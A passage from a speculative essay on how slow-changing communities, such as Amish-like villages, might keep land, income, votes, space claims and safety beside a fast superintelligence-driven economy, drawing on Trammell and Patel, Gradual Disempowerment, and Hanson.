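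The tax would be hard for any one country to collect. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that once machines can do all the work, nearly all income will go to the owners of capital, and those who save most will pull further ahead. Owners could also move their capital more easily than now, because a robot factory needs no local workers. If their capital doubles every year, owners who put all new investment abroad will soon have most of their capital there. The tax would therefore have to apply everywhere, perhaps including in space. Governments have never imposed a tax that widely, but a single superintelligence could.

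### Keeping the land

Owning land protects the villagers only if they can afford to keep it. Suppose a farmer earns $40,000 a year from a farm worth $400,000 and pays an annual property tax of 1%. Her income grows by 2% a year, but the price of her land rises with the incomes of her fast neighbours.

| Year | Her income | Value of the farm | Tax | Tax as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40,000 | $400,000 | $4,000 | 10% |
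| 5 | $44,200 | $1.5 million | $14,900 | 34% |
| 10 | $48,800 | $5.5 million | $55,100 | 113% |
| 15 | $53,800 | $20 million | $205,000 | 380% |
| 20 | $59,400 | $76 million | $760,000 | 1,279% |

By the tenth year, the tax is more than she earns, and by the twentieth it is nearly 13 times her income, although the rate has not changed. She could pay it by selling 1% of her land each year, and she would be very rich if she sold the rest. But if every farmer in the village did the same to pay the tax, the village would have 82% of its fields left after 20 years and 37% after a century.

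Land prices might not rise so fast. Trammell and Patel note that land and other natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income, and they see few signs that this share is rising. But a low share doesn't by itself keep land cheap. If the share stayed at 5% while the economy grew to 190 times its size, income from land would also be 190 times as large. Even if the share fell to 0.5%, that income would be 19 times as large as before. If the price of her farm rose by the same factor, the tax would still be about 1.3 times her income.

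Averages may mislead here, because some places would be much more valuable to a fast economy than others. Trammell and Patel point out that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. A village on top of a rare mineral would draw attention sooner than one on poor grazing land, which might go unnoticed for decades.

So far, the price of American farmland has risen much more slowly. It averaged $4,500 an acre in 2026, nearly 44% more than in 2020, or about 6% a year, according to the American Farm Bureau Federation's *Farmland Values Climb to New Highs as Cash Rents Hold Near Records* (2026). Data centres have pushed some offers far above that average. *Data Centers Not the Only Threat to Rural America* (Gibbons and Hoff, 2026) mentions a Kentucky farmer who refused $33 million for her land, a Pennsylvania farmer who refused $15 million, and a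 Wisconsin farmer who reportedly refused more than $70 million.

These refusals show that some owners will refuse almost any price, but to survive, a village needs nearly all its owners and their heirs to do the same. In a village of 50 farms, if each family had only a 1% chance of selling in any year, about nine farms would be sold within 20 years.

Two changes in the law would remove most of the danger. The government could tax farmland on what it earns as a farm, as many American states already do, which would hold the farmer's tax at about a tenth of her income. The village could also put its land in a trust that bars members from selling it. Fast adopters could not then buy the fields, even if they could use them far more productively. But the trust would also prevent a farmer's daughter who wanted to leave from selling her share to pay for a new life.

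### Protection from people who no longer need you

Such laws last only while lawmakers support them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments look after their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. States that live on oil money depend less on their citizens and tend to respond to them less. If AI did the work and the fighting, every government could end up in that position. The argument is about humanity as a whole, but it applies most strongly to slow adopters, because a community that earns 1% of a country's income today would earn about 0.008% of it after 20 years at the growth rates above.

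Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to get land, energy and food. They compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

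An income from the government would prevent absolute disempowerment, but it could worsen the loss of influence. A government needs its citizens' cooperation to collect taxes, but if it pays them instead, it can threaten to stop. A village that lived on these payments might have to accept the new schooling to keep them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response, argues that people would keep control because they would own the AI systems and receive the income. Even if AIs earned wages, people could tax away more than half. Leaders with truthful AI advisers would also see the danger coming and have strong reasons to prevent it. The critic thinks that a few people gaining extreme power, or badly aligned AI causing a catastrophe, is about ten times more likely than all humans losing power to AI that does what people want. This is a good argument that humanity as a whole would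 keep control, but few slow adopters would be among the owners, so they could still lose their influence to other people rather than to machines.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without resisting. He argues that people interpret a new technology, argue about it and organise against it, which can slow or reverse its spread. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people must still decide to walk through. Votes against data centres in American towns support his objection for now, but those voters still did much of the country's work, which gave them power. Trammell and Patel suggest that people can also have power because they are able to destroy things. A peaceful village that supplied nothing important would have neither source of power.

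If a benevolent superintelligence ran the common authority, it would protect the villagers even if they weren't useful. The danger would come from the people it obeyed. If it carried out whatever most voters wanted, a majority of fast adopters could quickly end the village's tax treatment. The village would be safer if nobody could change its basic guarantees without its consent, though fast adopters would then have to accept a refusal even when they had a good reason to ask for a change. As in Christiano's proposal, slow adopters would probably have to settle such terms early, while they still made up much of the electorate.

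### Voting by copies

Some fast adopters may come to live as software and could then copy themselves. If one woman became two and her number kept doubling every year, there would be 8.6 billion of her after 33 years, more than the number of people alive today. With one vote each, the copies could outvote everyone else. They might want a slow village's wheat fields for more computers, even if they wished the villagers no harm.

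One way to stop a person from gaining votes by copying herself is to make all her copies share a single vote. That is fair on the first day, when they agree about everything. After fifty years they will have different work, friends and opinions, and if there are a billion of them, each could reasonably complain that she has only a billionth of a say. Making copies wait 18 years to vote, as children do, would only delay the problem, because she could make a billion at once and wait.

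A better rule might limit how fast any community's total votes can grow, whether it adds people by birth or by copying. A limit of 3% a year would hardly affect the Amish, whose population has grown at about that rate in recent years. A community that grew faster by copying would have to divide its capped votes among more people. This would severely restrict fast adopters, but it would count copies and babies equally as people.

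Income raises the same difficulty. Trammell and Patel expect the future to belong to the richest and most patient savers as long as inequality can grow without limit. If governments capped inequality, the people with the most descendants would take over instead. Giving every new person an equal income would therefore reward whoever made the most copies. Giving each community a fixed income would avoid this. The common authority could also stop any community from saving its way to owning everything by requiring the rich to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, a rule that Trammell and Patel discuss.

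### Claims on space

People who choose to change slowly may also find that others have already claimed everything beyond the Earth. *Stratified Utopia* considers the possibility that groups will divide up the universe very early, perhaps as soon as someone can build probes that copy themselves. Villagers who care only about their valley might then trade their claim on distant galaxies for a promise that others will leave the valley alone. The trade would be good for them, but their great-grandchildren might want those galaxies and no longer have a claim to them.

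A common authority could prevent this by reserving a share of space for people who have not made up their minds. *Stratified Utopia* cites an estimate that humanity might control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies before meeting other civilisations. If each galaxy has 100 billion stars, even the lower figure is more than a million stars for each person alive today. Reserving one star in a thousand would still leave over 1,000 for each person, and everyone in a hurry could use the other 99.9%.

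Slow adopters can count on a reserve of galaxies only if it stays uninhabited. Fast adopters might object that this wastes space where billions of happy people could live in the meantime, and they could offer to borrow the reserve and give it back later. But giving it back would mean evicting everyone born there, which a benevolent authority would be reluctant to do.

The authority would also have to be present wherever it enforced the rule, because news of a violation in another large galaxy would take millions of years to reach Earth. It would have to send its own agents with the first probes, or ahead of them, and forbid anyone to launch without its agents.

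### Technologies that no border stops

A village can't keep out an engineered virus the way it can keep out advertisements and memory upgrades. Suppose there are 10,000 fast communities, and each has a one in a million chance per year of releasing something that would kill people everywhere. The combined risk is about 1% a year, or 63% over a century. To reduce it to 1% a century, each community would have to keep its risk to about one in 100 million a year.

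Ramsahoye hopes that defences can keep ahead of weapons, so that communities can stay open to each other and still be safe. With good enough defences, the village could go on as it is and let others research what they like. Otherwise, somebody has to stop the weapon where people are making it. A superintelligence would need to inspect laboratories in every fast community and ban some research, including well-intentioned work. This is the heaviest restriction on fast adopters, but also the easiest to justify, because the virus would kill them too.

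Slow communities could not be completely exempt from outside intervention. If nobody inspected villages, someone might hide a laboratory in one. Villagers might also need a vaccine they would rather refuse, although a superintelligence could perhaps protect them less intrusively, such as by destroying the virus before it reached them.

### What protection would cost

Despite all these threats, an optimist can argue that slow communities need very little and a fast economy would have plenty. The world economy now produces roughly $120 trillion a year. If it grew 190-fold, an income of $100,000 for each of 80 million slow adopters, about 1% of humanity, would take 0.035% of its output. Leaving them 1% of the world's natural resources would cost about 0.05% of output, as long as such resources account for 5% of all income. Trammell and Patel expect that share to approach 100% if people eventually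 fill the world with solar panels and robot factories, but even then the cost would be only 1%. If fast adopters surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, they would give up about one part in two billion of its energy by letting the Earth keep its sunlight.

By these calculations, protecting slow communities would take few resources, but that doesn't mean anyone would do it. Rich countries could end most extreme poverty today for a small share of their income, but they have not. In a market, the village's sunlight would go to the highest bidder, however little that bidder needed it. The optimist's case therefore depends on the superintelligence being benevolent and having the power to enforce its guarantees. If both conditions hold, abundance makes its task much easier, because fast adopters would have little reason to fight over such small amounts.

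Money is a poor measure of some of the limits, however, and most of them bind slow adopters too.

| Threat | Remedy | Limit on fast adopters | Limit on slow adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages too low to live on | Income from a tax on capital | They pay the tax wherever they move their capital | They depend on the payments |
| Rising land taxes | Tax based on farm income, and land held in trust | They cannot buy the land at any price | Members cannot sell it either |
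| Loss of political weight | Guarantees that change only with the village's consent | They cannot outvote the village on these | They cannot reopen other communities' guarantees |
| Copies | A limit on the growth of each community's votes | New copies share votes | So do the children of very large families |
| Early claims on space | A reserve held in trust | They leave part of space empty | Their share does not grow with their numbers |
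| Dangerous technology | Inspections and bans | They give up some research | They accept inspections, and perhaps vaccines |

### A community or a reserve

A village that kept its land, income and safety on these terms might resemble a nature reserve more than an independent community. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could become like cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". The villagers would have no way to resist if the superintelligence changed its mind. A long tradition in political philosophy holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the kindness depends on the master's will.

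The comparison with a reserve is partly right, but it applies to fast adopters as well. A superintelligence that could overrule the village could also overrule the city, so the lawyer with the memory upgrade would depend on it for her safety just as the farmer would. Small communities have rarely been able to secure their own safety anyway. The Amish refuse military service and rely on others to defend them, and many small countries survive because larger ones leave them alone.

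The village would still depend on outsiders in ways the city would not. Its members would understand less about the system that protected them and have less influence over it. They could ask a superintelligence to explain, and each could have an AI representative to argue for the village in negotiations, but they would have to accept a good deal without checking it.

Animals in a reserve do not know they are in one, cannot leave, and have no say in how the wardens run it. The comparison is much weaker if the villagers know who protects them, are free to leave with enough money to start again, make their own rules, and can refuse changes to the terms of the arrangement. A farmer who understands all this and prefers to stay has chosen her life at least as freely as most people do now. A village behind a firewall that kept its members ignorant of their protector would be a reserve, even if they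 were happy there.

Acceptance doesn't settle everything, because some people live simply in order to depend on their own work and their neighbours, and they lose part of that if nothing they do can end in disaster. How much they lose depends on how the superintelligence helps. If it topped up the farmer's income to a fixed level every year, a good harvest would gain her nothing, as with the woman in Yudkowsky's example, whose AI made sure she ended up with a million dollars whatever she earned. If it guaranteed her land and safety but left the harvest to her, her work would still determine how well she lived. She might then starve in a bad enough year, so the village could also ask for a promise of rescue from famine, but no further help.

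Children born into a slow community never accepted its terms, so being able to leave matters most for them. Each generation could also review the arrangement when it came of age. That would not free them from the superintelligence, but they would at least have considered for themselves the terms they live under.

### Competition for the future

Robin Hanson's work suggests a reason to doubt that slow communities would last beside a superintelligent economy. If some groups grow faster than others and pass on whatever made them grow, those groups will eventually hold almost everything. *Stratified Utopia* describes his argument that long competition favours those who plan furthest ahead, and so could eliminate people who care mainly about ordinary life near home.

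Hanson also expects selection to favour some slow communities. In *The Insular Fertile Future*, he notes that rich societies have fewer children than they need to replace themselves. If the population halved every two generations, humanity would die out in roughly 1,600 years. He thinks it more likely that groups that have many children and shield them from outside influence would replace everyone else. In *Cultural Rationality*, he predicts that the descendants of groups like the Amish and the Haredim will "win" within a few centuries. If the Amish kept doubling every 22 years, they would reach 8 billion in a little over 300 years.

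*Cultural Evolution 2* (2015), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes this as a race between how fast a minority has children and how fast the majority absorbs them. Readers had trouble finding a historical case where the minority had won. When one people did replace another, as the Anglo-Saxons replaced the Celts in England, an invasion had usually helped. That is some evidence against Hanson, though few past minorities combined large families with such high retention for centuries.

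A superintelligence would change the competition, because large families are no advantage over someone who can copy herself and double her numbers every year. Trammell and Patel argue that large families also would not help much in an economy where wealth comes from capital. If nobody intervened, fast-changing communities would therefore probably outcompete those with high birth rates. Hanson's prediction about the Amish makes more sense if people can't copy minds, or if an authority stops them.

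But an authority strong enough to stop copying could also halt the selection that worries Hanson. Selection occurs only if faster-growing groups gain a larger share of something that matters, such as land, votes or stars. If the authority fixed those shares, a group could multiply as much as it liked without taking anything from its neighbours. Governments could never do this for long because rivals who ignored the rule could conquer them. A single superintelligence with stable aims would have no rivals. Hanson seems right about any world that lacks such an authority, including one where several superintelligences seriously compete, but a benevolent superintelligence in charge would remove the mechanism his argument relies on.

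Stopping selection also has a drawback. Ramsahoye calls a world in which cultures last forever without any process to improve them "perpetual pluralism", and counts it as a lesser moral catastrophe. A cruel community with a guaranteed share of land would never lose it to a kinder one. The authority could reduce this danger by attaching the shares to people instead of places. Anyone who left a cruel community would take their share with them, so the community would shrink as people moved away. Children and copies would split the shares of the people who made them, so no group could gain by multiplying.

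This rule would be hard on the slow communities that are growing fastest now. If every Amish couple had five children, each child would get a fifth of the parents' land, and a married couple would have two-fifths as much land as each set of parents had. Children who left the community would take their fifth with them, so their leaving would not free up land for those who stayed. If every couple started with 100 acres, couples four generations later would have about 2.6 acres each. They could not buy more from outsiders who held their own land in trust. They would need to have fewer children, leave farming, or look for land away from the Earth.
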